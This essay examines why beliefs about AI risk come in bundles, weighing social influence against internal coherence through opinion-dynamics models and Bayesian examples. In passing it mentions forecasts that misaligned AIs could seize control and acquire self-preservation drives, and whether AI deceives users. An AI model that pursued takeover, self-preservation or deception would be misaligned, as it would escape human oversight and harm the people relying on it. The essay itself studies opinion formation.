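# Why beliefs about AI risk come in bundles: social influence or internal coherence

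## Bundled positions on AI risk and two ways to explain them

Beliefs about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) tend to come in bundles. Someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe will often also expect powerful AI soon, think it will have goals of its own, and want companies to slow down. One explanation is that these beliefs support one another, so holding one gives a person reason to hold the rest. Another is that people adopt the views of those they resemble and trust, including views that have little to do with each other. Both explanations can apply to the same person.

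Daniel Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan have each answered most of these questions in public. Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Narayanan expects people to outperform the best AI systems at many jobs for at least another 50 years, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), which the two wrote with several others.

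Their other answers divide the same way. Kokotajlo thinks that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control within a couple of years to misaligned AIs, which act against the intent of their developers or users. Narayanan and a co-author, Sayash Kapoor, see AI as a tool that people can keep under control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, and they decline to put a probability on it because they think such numbers have no real grounding. They worry more about bias, job losses, mass surveillance and concentrated power than about the loss of control on which Kokotajlo's case rests. Kokotajlo wants a slowdown, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an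 ordinary technology.

In the Asterisk essay, both sides still agree that nobody has solved alignment (the problem of training AIs to behave as people intend), that current AIs should not control critical systems, and that developers should have to disclose their safety measures. Some of the co-authors spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. They say they disagree "wildly" about the longer run.

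### The camps

Four loose camps recur in arguments over AI risk, and some people belong to more than one of them.

The AI safety community consists of researchers and advocates concerned mainly with loss of control over advanced AI and with catastrophe. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces it to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and to effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with limited resources. Many effective altruists give priority to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Some estimates in this camp are very high. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams,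 2026) says that many people in and around the camp have "coalesced around" the view that AI will soon automate its own improvement, become superintelligent and transform the world soon after. Support for slowing AI development is common in this camp and extends to people who build the systems. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told CBS News that the pace of AI's growth was a warning sign and a reason to slow down (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026).

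The AI ethics community focuses mainly on present harms such as bias, surveillance and unaccountable power. Its members tend to blame these harms on social institutions that build old inequalities into new software, whereas a safety researcher might look for a badly specified objective. Many also make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that concern about unlikely catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) takes a position close to theirs, attacking technology "prophets" who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe. AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom write papers together, though both communities broadly supported the 2023 call for a moratorium on AI research.

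People who favour faster AI development are often called accelerationists. The word has become something of an insult, as has "doomer" for the other side, according to Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. One of the survey's answer options defines the accelerationist position as building more powerful and more general systems "as fast as possible". Opposing a pause is a weaker position. The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected to Hendrycks that enforcing a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who debated Kokotajlo, thinks it is too early to pause, yet he gives a runaway acceleration of AI research before 2029 a chance of up to 20%.

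Another camp, best known through Narayanan and Kapoor, sees AI as an ordinary technology. Its members count electricity and the internet as ordinary too, so they expect large effects, but over decades, because firms, laws and habits change slowly however fast the software improves. Williams, who leans towards a neighbouring view called "responsible AI scepticism", accepts that progress is rapid and doubts only the speed and scale that the safety camp forecasts.

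### The explanations and their vocabulary

The coherence explanation is that a person holds the beliefs in a bundle together because they support one another, logically or as evidence. If this were the only cause, people who had never met could study the same evidence from the same starting assumptions and arrive at much the same bundle. The social explanation is that people adopt the views of those they resemble, trust or mix with. Two communities with the same evidence could then end up with different bundles, and which beliefs went together would be partly an accident of history.

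In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) used the term "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts another. He distinguished logical, psychological and social sources of constraint, and thought the social sources were the strongest and the logical ones the weakest. He also observed that ideas spread in "packages" whose promoters present them as natural wholes.

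Even if people picked up a bundle of beliefs from their friends, those beliefs could still be correct. Williams points out that the safety camp seems to have forecast AI capabilities better than many of its critics. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it got one in July 2025.

Several other processes can produce a bundle, or the appearance of one. One is a common cause, meaning a single prior belief, trait or experience that leads a person to positions on several questions. A candidate is the expectation that AI will enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's group traces its largest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor to this expectation. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking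 Beneath the AI Debate*, proposes a broader candidate, whether AI is "normal" at all. A common cause of this sort fits the coherence explanation, since the person reasons from one belief to the others. But someone with a trait such as a taste for thought experiments might warm to several unusual ideas about AI without inferring any of them from the rest or copying anyone.

Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. It affects which views influence people, because those who mostly talk to people who share some of their views will mostly hear the other views common in that circle. It also makes influence hard to detect, since friends who agree may have become friends because they agreed. Organisations raise the same problem through selection, which means that people join a group because they already hold its views. For example, the staff of an AI safety institute may all have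 expected catastrophe before they joined.

Selection doesn't change anyone's views, so it cannot create a bundle in the whole population. But it can make a bundle look tighter in a survey than it is, depending on where the respondents come from. Field recruited survey respondents mainly from authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, but found most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship programme. If the fellows share several views that the conference authors lack, those views will correlate in the combined sample even if they are unrelated within each group.

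Issue alignment is a correlation across a population between positions on different issues. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. To calculate it, one expresses each person's answers to two questions as distances above or below the group's average, in units of the typical spread of answers (the standard deviation), then multiplies each person's two distances together and averages the products. If people who are above average on one question tend to be above average on the other, *r* is positive. If they tend to be below average on the other, *r* is negative, and if there is no straight-line tendency, it is close to zero.

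If two yes-or-no questions each split 100 people evenly, about 50 people give matching answers when *r* is 0, 75 when it is 0.5, and all 100 when it is 1. Field reports a coefficient of −0.23 between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation) and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks. In the same evenly split setup, that would mean about 62 people in 100 either know the term and reject the statement or do not know it and accept it. This tendency has many exceptions, and it is not far from what chance can produce. In a sample of 111 people, two unrelated answers give a coefficient beyond 0.19 in one direction or the other about one time in 20.

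Even a strong correlation between beliefs does not show what causes it. A better test for coherence would be to change one belief and see whether others change too. This effect, called spillover, would occur if people persuaded that AI will arrive later also became less worried about catastrophe.

### Which pairs of beliefs are puzzling

Whether a correlation between two beliefs needs a social explanation depends on how much the truth of one changes the probability of the other. We can express this using P(A), the probability that A is true, and P(A | B), the probability that A is true given that B is true.

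Some pairs of beliefs come close to entailment, with P(A | B) nearly 1 or nearly 0. Someone who gives extinction a 50% chance, as Irving does, can hardly agree with the statement in Field's survey that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", though they could still think that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance at 99%, overstates them. Another such pair in Field's survey is the statement that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" and the statement that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in them spontaneously. A strong negative correlation between these two shows mainly that respondents understood the questions. A survey with several nearly identical questions will produce a cluster of beliefs regardless of social influence, so the two clusters that Field found among experts, AI as tool and AI as agent,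 may partly reflect overlap between the questions.

Other pairs are evidential, meaning that B makes A more likely without guaranteeing it, so P(A | B) is higher than P(A). Arrival dates and the risk of catastrophe are related in this way, partly through arithmetic. Suppose two people agree that AI able to do everything humans can do would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe. One thinks such AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040, and the other gives it 10%. Their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 are then 18% and 2%. An early date also leaves less time to make the systems safe, which should widen the gap. Similarly, anyone who believes that "we can always just turn off our AIs" has a reason to worry less.

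The remaining pairs have no obvious link, and P(A | B) is about equal to P(A). The standard example is the risk of extinction and whether AIs deserve moral concern. Whether an AI can suffer does not determine whether it would kill everyone. In Field's survey, 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare that people should care about, and Field reports that this view "correlates minimally with other beliefs". The safety researchers agreed more strongly, averaging 4.29 on a five-point scale against 3.29 for academics, but they made up only about 9% of the sample.

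A correlation between two beliefs is puzzling only when they have no obvious link. If one belief entails or supports the other, people who think the matter through will tend to hold both, and so will people who copy a friend who has thought it through. We would expect the correlation under either explanation, so finding it does little to decide between them. If one belief is evidence for the other, the two might correlate more strongly than the evidence warrants, but showing this would require knowing how strong the correlation should be. If neither belief bears on the other, reasoning from one to the other cannot explain the correlation, which leaves social influence, a common cause, or a quirk of the sample.

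However, people disagree about which pairs these are. Strictly, the probabilities should be written P(A | B, K), where K is everything else a person believes, and K differs from camp to camp. For example, a person who pictures future AI as something like a new species may conclude from this both that it could seize control and that it could have a welfare, which links extinction risk to moral concern. Extinction risk and present harms look factually unrelated, since a biased hiring system is no less biased if a later AI kills everyone. A person who accepts the distraction argument will still connect them, because money and attention are limited, but that connection concerns what to prioritise and gives no reason to think extinction less likely.

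Even the step from arrival dates to policy can be challenged. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that the debate over AI safety, including whether to slow down, should focus on how soon AI will begin to improve itself rapidly.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe their own worldview and that of *AI 2027* as coherent wholes, and warn that anyone who mixes the two risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". But they later write that their case for gradual economic effects and their case for safety share a few basic premises, such as the rejection of superintelligence, and are otherwise largely separate, so a reader can coherently accept one and doubt the other. The two passages are compatible if the worldview's coherence comes mostly from the shared premises. The AI Futures Project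 rejects those premises. Its members think self-improving AI would overturn the calculations about what AI cannot do, which for them undermines both the forecast of slow economic change and the low estimate of danger. Kokotajlo would therefore find a correlation between those two beliefs natural, while a reader who accepted the premises but found the two arguments otherwise separate would have some reason to wonder what caused it.

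## Models in which social influence links unrelated beliefs

Several researchers have used computer simulations to test whether social influence alone could link unrelated beliefs. They create a population of simplified people, called agents, give each agent some opinions, and let the agents influence one another by a fixed rule. The opinions can be just numbers, so the modeller knows that none of them supports any other, whereas two real beliefs measured in a survey might have a hidden connection.

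### Copying from similar neighbours

In *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997), the political scientist Robert Axelrod assumed that people copy those who already resemble them. The agents in his model are like villages on a square grid, and each interacts only with its neighbors to the north, south, east and west. Every village has a list of features, which could stand for dress, religion or opinions, and each feature takes one of several values, called traits. The model starts with randomly assigned traits.

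The simulation then repeats a single step, described in *Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996). The computer picks a village, one of its neighbours, and a feature. If the two villages match on that feature, the first copies its neighbour on some other feature where they differ. If they don't match, nothing happens. The chance of copying is therefore the share of features on which the two already agree. For example, two villages with the lists 4-1-7-7-2 and 4-9-7-3-5 match on two features out of five, so the chance is 40%. If the first village copies the second digit, its list becomes 4-9-7-7-2 and the chance rises to 60%. Villages that match on nothing never influence each other. The run stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different.

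Axelrod simulated a grid of 100 villages, each with five features and 15 possible traits per feature. The runs ended with an average of 20 distinct regions. All villages in a region had the same five traits, so someone who knew one trait could usually guess the other four. But the traits have no content, and another run would link different ones. Axelrod concluded that when traits correlate across regions, "one should not assume that there is some natural way" in which they belong together.

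The number of regions depends on how often neighbours start out with nothing in common. With five features and 15 traits, two random villages have nothing in common with probability (14/15)⁵, or about 71%. With only five traits, the probability is (4/5)⁵, or about 33%. When Axtell and Joshua Epstein reproduced that case in a different simulation, they got an average of 1.2 regions, which is nearly complete uniformity. Adding features has the opposite effect to adding traits, because each feature gives neighbours another chance to have something in common. With 15 features and 15 traits, the probability of no overlap falls to about 36%, and the map again becomes nearly uniform.

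Axelrod's regions are fragile, however. When Axtell and colleagues let the agents move around and meet new neighbours, the average number of cultures fell from about 20 to 1.1. When they paired agents at random regardless of location, all ten runs ended with a single culture. They point out that several cultures can last in this model only if agents with no traits in common have no chance of influencing each other. A small chance is enough to produce uniformity in the long run. So is a small rate of random change in traits, because two such agents will eventually match on one by chance.

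In *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, Flache and Macy (2011) found a more robust version of the model, in which an agent responds to several neighbours together, so one neighbour who has drifted from the local culture has less influence. They concluded that diversity may persist because groups can discourage experimentation among their own members.

This matters for the AI debate because its camps constantly read and answer each other. Kokotajlo and Narayanan have even written an essay together. Under Axelrod's original rule, people in such close contact who already agree on a good deal would keep converging until they agreed on everything. If social influence does hold each camp's beliefs together, it must work in a way that lets the camps stay different despite this contact.

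### How a small leaning becomes a large divide

*Why do liberals drink lattes?* (DellaPosta, Shi and Macy, 2015) applies this idea to real data, using 22,572 correlations between pairs of answers given from 1972 to 2010 in the General Social Survey, a survey of Americans. Liberals and conservatives differed on guns and prayer, but also on matters with no obvious political content. Liberals preferred jazz, blues and reggae, and conservatives preferred country and gospel. Conservatives were more likely to think that people trust science too much, but liberals were more likely to read horoscopes.

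DellaPosta and colleagues found that much of the correlation between lifestyle and politics remained after they controlled for possible common causes such as age, class, schooling and region. They also argue that it is too easy to invent an explanation for each link. A researcher can explain why farmers like country music, but there were 14,436 statistically significant lifestyle correlations to explain. In response to the comedian Stephen Colbert's suggestion that liberals like foreign things, they ask how that would explain liberals' taste for home-grown mysticism.

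In one simulation, agents repeatedly interacted with their neighbours and adopted some of their opinions. Similar agents interacted more and so influenced each other more, which made them even more similar. Opinions with no intrinsic connection became widely aligned as a result.

They then let each agent's demographic background affect its opinions directly, and even a very small effect grew into a large divide. Suppose, for example, that 52% of older people and 48% of younger people like country music, and the same percentages favour some tax. In a population that is half old and half young, with no social influence, the correlation between liking country music and favouring the tax would be 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016, which is too small for an ordinary survey to detect. But if older people mostly talk to each other and copy whatever is slightly more common around them, the 52% can grow.

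The slight leaning also helps explain how a link between beliefs can appear across a large country. Without one, fans of country music might by chance come to favour the tax in one town and oppose it in the next, and the two would cancel out in a national sample. A leaning that is the same everywhere tips most towns in the same direction. In *Potential Extensions of Axelrod's Culture Model* (1995), Axelrod suggested a similar experiment, giving northern and southern villages different values on one or two features to see whether whole cultures would form along the north-south line.

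If DellaPosta and colleagues are right, surveys will tend to mislead people who look for the causes of beliefs inside individuals. Ten friends who have copied one another are closer to one observation than to ten, but a survey that doesn't record friendships counts them as ten. In *Assortative Social Networks and Neutral Cultural Evolution*, a page from his notebooks, the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes the results of regressing people's answers on their social traits as "weird hybrids" of genuine links and the effects of views spreading from person to person. He offers this as an intuition and mentions a model of random copying that seems to count against it, because every group in that model ends up with the same mix of traits.

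The General Social Survey had no question about lattes, so the claim in the title went untested until Mutz and Rao (2018). For *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, they asked about 1,000 American coffee drinkers what they would order in a coffee shop in the morning. The results weakly supported the stereotype, with 16% of liberals choosing a latte, compared with 11% of moderates and 9% of conservatives.

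Mutz and Rao then tested four explanations one at a time. In their regression for yes-or-no outcomes, a one-point move towards the liberal end of a seven-point scale had a coefficient of 0.08. People with higher incomes, women, and people with more Starbucks branches in their ZIP code all drank more lattes, but controlling for any one of these left the coefficient at 0.08. It fell to 0.01 when they controlled for nationalism, measured by agreement with statements such as that the world would be better if people elsewhere were more like Americans. They concluded that conservatives avoid lattes because the name sounds foreign.

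That is close to the explanation that DellaPosta and colleagues had dismissed. It is a reason not to decide too quickly that two things are unrelated, since an attitude that nobody has measured may link them. Still, the test doesn't settle much about the general theory. It covers a single preference, and it didn't test the social explanation because the survey recorded nothing about respondents' friends. The estimate of 0.01 has a standard error of 0.04, so taken alone it does not exclude 0.08. People could also have picked up their nationalism, along with their politics, from those around them.

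The amplification result may matter more for AI, because it makes a common cause harder to separate from social influence. Suppose people who enjoy thought experiments are slightly more willing both to take extinction from AI seriously and to care about the welfare of AIs. That taste alone might explain almost none of the correlation between the two views. But if those people also work together, read the same blogs and become friends, social influence could produce most of the correlation, and the taste could explain why it formed between these two views.

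### Learning what goes with what

In the simulations by Axelrod and by DellaPosta and colleagues, influence depends on how near or how similar people are to each other. The sociologists Amir Goldberg and Sarah Stein (2018), in *Beyond Social Contagion*, showed that bundles can form without separate networks, because people learn which things go together, as well as which are popular, by watching others.

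Each agent in the model has preferences for different practices and associations that record how strongly it connects each practice with the others. At each step, one agent observes another displaying two practices. Agents are more likely to display practices they like. The observer strengthens its association between the two practices, then tries a random change to whichever of its two preferences is weaker. It keeps the change only if its preferences now fit its associations better, which means that it feels more similarly about practices it thinks belong together. Someone who connects jazz with cycling, for example, will drift towards liking both or disliking both.

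The agents develop similar ideas about which practices go together, but they split over which set they prefer. This happens even when any agent can observe any other, a condition under which plain copying would make the population uniform. In this model, when people see jazz fans cycling, those who like jazz may take up cycling, while those who dislike jazz may come to like cycling less.

A newcomer to AI debates could learn in the same way. If the people who predict superintelligence within a few years also talk about AI welfare, a newcomer who finds the prediction silly may become less sympathetic to AI welfare too, without hearing an argument about it. Converse described something similar when he remarked that promoters present packages of ideas as natural wholes, but in Goldberg and Stein's model a package can form without a promoter.

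The model also complicates the contrast between social influence and coherence, because each agent tries to keep its own beliefs consistent but learns from others which beliefs go together. Someone who learned this way could sincerely report that two beliefs belong together, and find the pairing sensible, when the only basis for it was that the same people had always voiced both. Asking people whether their views on AI are coherent would therefore not reveal which explanation was right.

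### Mistrust among people who want the truth

The agents in these simulations have tastes and customs, which are neither true nor false, but disputes about AI are partly about facts. Most participants would say they follow the evidence on those facts. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor gave their agents facts to investigate. They wanted to understand why people in the United States who doubt climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership poses little risk.

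Each agent faces two unrelated problems. In each problem it must choose between two actions, A and B, as a doctor might choose between two pills. This is called a two-armed bandit problem. The agents know that A succeeds half the time. B succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, where ε is a small number, and the agents do not know which. B is in fact better in both problems. Each agent begins with a random credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round, an agent who thinks B is better tries it *n* times and reports the number of successes to the whole group. An agent who thinks A is better uses A, which gives the group no new information.

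Suppose first that the agents trust each other completely and update by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Let ε be 0.1, so that B works either 60% or 40% of the time. An undecided agent, with a credence of 0.5 that B is better, hears that B has worked six times out of ten. This result is (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25, times as likely if B is the better action, so the agent's credence rises to 2.25/3.25, about 0.69. Groups like this always end in agreement. Sometimes unlucky early results lead them to agree on A, and the mistake is then permanent because nobody tests B any more.

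Weatherall and O’Connor then made the agents unsure whether to believe each other's reports. For this they used a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for learning from uncertain evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that B is better and E the reported result. Write P_i for an agent's probabilities before hearing the report and P_f for its probabilities afterwards. Then

P_f(H) = P_i(H | E) · P_f(E) + P_i(H | not E) · P_f(not E).

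Under this formula, the agent works out what it would believe if the result were real and what it would believe if it were not, then averages the two, weighting each by how likely it now thinks that case is. If the agent is sure of the report, P_f(E) is 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

The remaining step is to say how far an agent believes a report, and this is where unrelated beliefs come in:

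P_f(E) = max(1 − *d* · *m* · (1 − P_i(E)), 0).

Here *d* is the distance between the listener's and reporter's beliefs, and *m* is the strength of mistrust. When *d* is 0, the listener accepts the report as certain. Trust falls linearly as *d* grows, and falls faster when *m* is larger. The factor 1 − P_i(E) makes the decline more gradual for results the listener already expected, and the "max" keeps the probability from going below zero.

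The distance *d* between two agents combines their differences on both problems. If they differ by *x* on the first and *y* on the second, then *d* = √(*x*² + *y*²), the straight-line distance between two points on a square. Agents who agree on both are 0 apart, and agents at opposite corners are about 1.41 apart.

Suppose a researcher called Mara gives a credence of 0.5 to the claim that a new way of monitoring AIs is better than the old one, and her colleague Tom gives it 0.6. They disagree sharply on whether powerful AI will arrive within ten years, to which Mara gives 0.05 and Tom 0.95. Tom then reports a favourable test of the monitoring method, a result Mara had thought 75% likely. The multiplier *m* is 2. If Mara judged Tom only by his views on monitoring, the distance *d* between them would be 0.1, and her credence that the result was real would rise to 1 − 0.1 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.95.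 But she judges him on both questions, so *d* is √(0.1² + 0.9²), or about 0.91, and his report lowers her credence from 0.75 to about 0.55.

Mara's confidence in the method changes with her confidence in the reported result. Suppose she would give the method 0.6 if the result were real and 0.2 if it were not. Weighted by her original credence of 0.75 in the result, these average to her original 0.5 for the method (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5). If her credence in the result rises to 0.95, her belief in the method rises to 0.58. If it falls to 0.55, her belief in the method falls to about 0.42. Tom's favorable report about monitoring has therefore made Mara more doubtful of monitoring, because he expects powerful AI soon.

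Weatherall and O'Connor call this anti-updating. P_f(E) falls below P_i(E) when *d* · *m* is greater than 1, so anti-updating begins beyond a distance of 1/*m*, whatever the listener expected. With *m* = 2, that distance is 0.5. Weatherall and O'Connor also ran a milder version, in which agents beyond this distance ignore each other, because it may seem far-fetched that people would treat a report as evidence of its opposite. The main results hold in both versions.

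### What happens as mistrust grows

Weatherall and O'Connor ran every combination of settings 1,024 times. If *m* is no more than 1/√2, about 0.71, even agents at opposite corners have some influence on each other, and the group always agrees eventually. When *m* is small, everyone usually finds the truth about both problems, though in some runs the whole group ends up right about one and wrong about the other. As *m* increases, more runs end with a lasting split on one problem, and at still higher values a split on both becomes practically certain.

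Because a population can split differently on each problem, they compared the correlation between the two beliefs with a baseline in which agents judged each problem separately. They ignored the correlation's sign because it didn't matter for their purposes which beliefs went together. The correlation was always above the baseline. An agent who trusts certain others on the first problem also trusts them on the second, so the beliefs of agents who trust each other develop together. Splits were also more common than in the baseline, because a second problem gives agents another way to be far apart in their beliefs.

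They also looked at groups that were already divided. Half the agents began certain that B was better in the first problem and half began certain that it was not, with random beliefs about the second. Because these certainties never change, they could equally represent a party or some other fixed identity. The second belief again tended to line up with the first, for every value of *m* at which the group split at all. Which camp ended up with which belief varied from run to run.

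In these runs the correlation was strongest at moderate levels of mistrust. The distance formula may explain this, at least in the version where agents ignore those they distrust. When *m* is 1, an agent ignores anyone at a distance of 1 or more, including everyone in the opposite camp. Members of the same camp are never that far apart, so they keep listening to each other and come to agree. If the two camps reach different answers, the beliefs are perfectly correlated. When *m* is greater than 1, agents within a camp can also lose trust in each other. The population then splits into four groups, one for each combination of answers, and the correlation falls.

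With four equal groups, the correlation would be zero, although everyone would belong to a faction that distrusted the rest. A correlation coefficient calculated from survey data can therefore reveal two opposed factions but fail to reveal four.

The results with three problems were much like those with two. The greatest possible distance rises to about 1.73, and correlations again peaked at intermediate levels of mistrust. In most cases they exceeded the baseline by less than with two problems, because agents can separate in more directions.

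Greater mistrust (a higher *m*) also leaves fewer agents with true beliefs, except within a small range of low values, where slower learning seems to help by preventing hasty agreement on the wrong answer. In divided groups, the share of agents who are wrong approaches a half. This happens because only agents who favour B test it, so the evidence that those who wrongly favour A need comes from people they no longer believe.

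The effect of adding topics depends largely on how agents decide whom to trust. Weatherall and O'Connor note that if agents judged one another by the belief they were closest on, extra topics would increase influence instead of reducing it. Axelrod's model is nearer to this rule, because each additional feature gives two villages another chance to have something in common. It is far from obvious which rule fits the people who argue about AI. Some may listen to anyone they share a little common ground with, while others may stop listening after a single disagreement.

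### Whether the mistrust is reasonable

Weatherall and O'Connor regard their agents' strategy as defensible. Nobody can observe reliability directly, and to someone who trusts their own judgement, a person who keeps reaching different conclusions looks unreliable. In their account, though, this sensible habit leads to widespread error in the community.

Zack Davis rewrote the model in Python, with a simpler formula for trust, and also got factions. In one run of 200 agents with three questions, some agents found the truth about all three, and the others settled into groups that were each wrong about something. But Davis disagrees that the rule for trust is reasonable despite its bad effects on the group. An agent who discounts a report because of the reporter's other beliefs is assuming that people with those beliefs produce misleading evidence, which is false in this model because every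 agent reports honestly. In Davis's view, people get the wrong answer when their trust in others doesn't match how trustworthy those others are.

I̶t̶ is hard to fault this as a diagnosis.

But the agents cannot know that everyone is honest, and Weatherall and O'Connor point to related models in which some agents do spread falsehoods and some mistrust protects the rest. Davis's point still implies that someone in the AI debate who wonders how far to believe the other side would do better to check its past forecasts and published results than to count the topics on which they agree.

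The agents are also unusually incurious, since one who thinks A is better never tries B, even once. If agents who doubted B tested it occasionally, they could correct themselves without trusting anyone. In real disputes, only some questions can be tested this way. A sceptic can test whether a current AI deceives its users, but nobody can test whether a future one will take over.

### Testing the models

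Weatherall and O'Connor describe their work as "how possibly" modelling, an attempt to find minimal conditions under which something could happen. They don't deny that common causes produce some real factions, and DellaPosta and colleagues likewise say that influences within individuals still matter. The simulations show that social influence is sufficient to link unrelated beliefs, given certain assumptions, but not that it linked any particular beliefs about AI. David Freeborn has built a rival model in which factions come from reasoning between related beliefs, and other models mix the two causes, so we can't tell which process produced a bundle just from the fact that it exists.

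The models' results also depend heavily on their assumptions. Axelrod programmed his agents to copy one another and deliberately left out anything that would make one trait suit another. He later proposed adding "cultural packages", practices that work well together but serve little purpose alone, and left open whether they would spread as efficiently as single traits. Many beliefs about AI probably fit together in this way. For example, a call to slow development makes more sense to someone who also expects danger.

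Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that data on who knows whom is rarely enough to determine whether friends share a view because of social influence. Homophily (the tendency to befriend similar people) and individual traits can also lead friends to hold the same view, and separating these causes using observational data alone requires strong assumptions.

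These models lead to different predictions. If a pairing of unrelated beliefs is a historical accident, communities with little contact should often pair them differently, unless some slight leaning pushes them all toward the same pairing. If Goldberg and Stein are right, people in opposing camps should give similar answers when asked which views go together. If mistrust is the cause, the same evidence about one question should persuade people less when it comes from someone who disagrees with them about another.

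Extinction risk and AI welfare are a reasonable pair of beliefs on which to test these models. Field found only weak correlations between views on AI welfare and the other beliefs in the bundle. The simplest explanation is that social influence has not linked them, at least among those respondents. A low correlation could also arise if people had split into four factions, one for each combination of views on extinction risk and AI welfare, but then most people would hold firm views on both questions and all four combinations would be common. A table of how many respondents gave each pair of answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

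## Models in which reasoning alone links beliefs

In the models of Axelrod and of Weatherall and O'Connor, beliefs on different questions become correlated because agents copy or mistrust one another. Such correlations can also arise among people who never meet, if they reason correctly about the same evidence but start with different views on a background question.

### How the same evidence can divide people

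A Bayesian network is a diagram of how someone thinks several claims are related. Each claim is a node. An arrow means that the probability of the claim at its tip depends on the claim at its tail, and a table gives that probability for each case. For example, an arrow might run from "the air pressure is low" to "it will rain", with a table listing a 90% chance of rain if the pressure is low and 10% if it is not. Someone who sees rain can then work backwards with Bayes' rule and become more confident that the pressure is low. Root nodes have no arrows leading into them, and each person supplies their own starting probabilities for these.

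If two people share this network, seeing rain cannot move their beliefs about the pressure in opposite directions. They may start with different views, but both treat rain as a sign of low pressure. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that people who share a network cannot move in opposite directions if every route from a root node to the evidence passes through the hypothesis. They can do so only if some background factor affects the evidence by a route that bypasses the hypothesis.

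Their example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that White is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing White, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Jones is playing White, so he concludes that Jones is. They agree about what good chess looks like, and neither has reasoned badly.

Psychologists had often treated this kind of movement as a sign of bias. In a well-known 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not, and both groups became more convinced of what they already thought. Jern and colleagues point out that a supporter who believed most experts were wrong about the death penalty could reasonably attribute the unwelcome finding to the researchers' bias. They say only that the results do not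 rule out this reasoning, not that the participants used it. Even when they filled in the tables and starting beliefs at random, two people with the same tables moved apart in roughly 5% to 12% of trials, depending on the network.

### A jump in AI capability

Let H be the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe and V the claim that advanced AI will have its own goals. The evidence, E, is a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. Suppose everyone agrees on how likely such a jump would be in each case:

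| Probability of a jump | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have its own goals | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| AI will not have its own goals | 0.4 | 0.6 |

These numbers are invented, but they have a possible explanation. If AI has its own goals, a sudden jump is one way for people to lose control of it, so jumps are more likely in a world heading for catastrophe. If AI is only a tool, a jump also gives people better defences, so jumps are slightly more likely in a world heading for a safe future.

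Ruth and Iain both give H a probability of 0.5, and before the jump neither thinks V has any bearing on H. But Ruth gives V a probability of 0.9 and Iain gives it 0.1. For Ruth, the probability of a jump is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76 if a catastrophe is coming, and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42 if not. When the jump happens, her belief in H rises to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.42), or about 0.64. For Iain the two probabilities are 0.44 and 0.58, so his belief in H falls to about 0.43, which is 21 percentage points below hers. With this table, anyone who gives V a probability above one in three becomes more worried, and anyone who gives it less becomes less worried.

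An example with four people shows how this affects a group. Each person starts with a different combination of a low or high belief in H (0.3 or 0.7) and a low or high belief in V (0.1 or 0.9).

| | H before | H after | V before | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Person 2 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Person 3 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Person 4 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

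Before the jump, the correlation between the two beliefs across the group is exactly zero. Afterwards it is about 0.47, although none of the four has spoken to the others.

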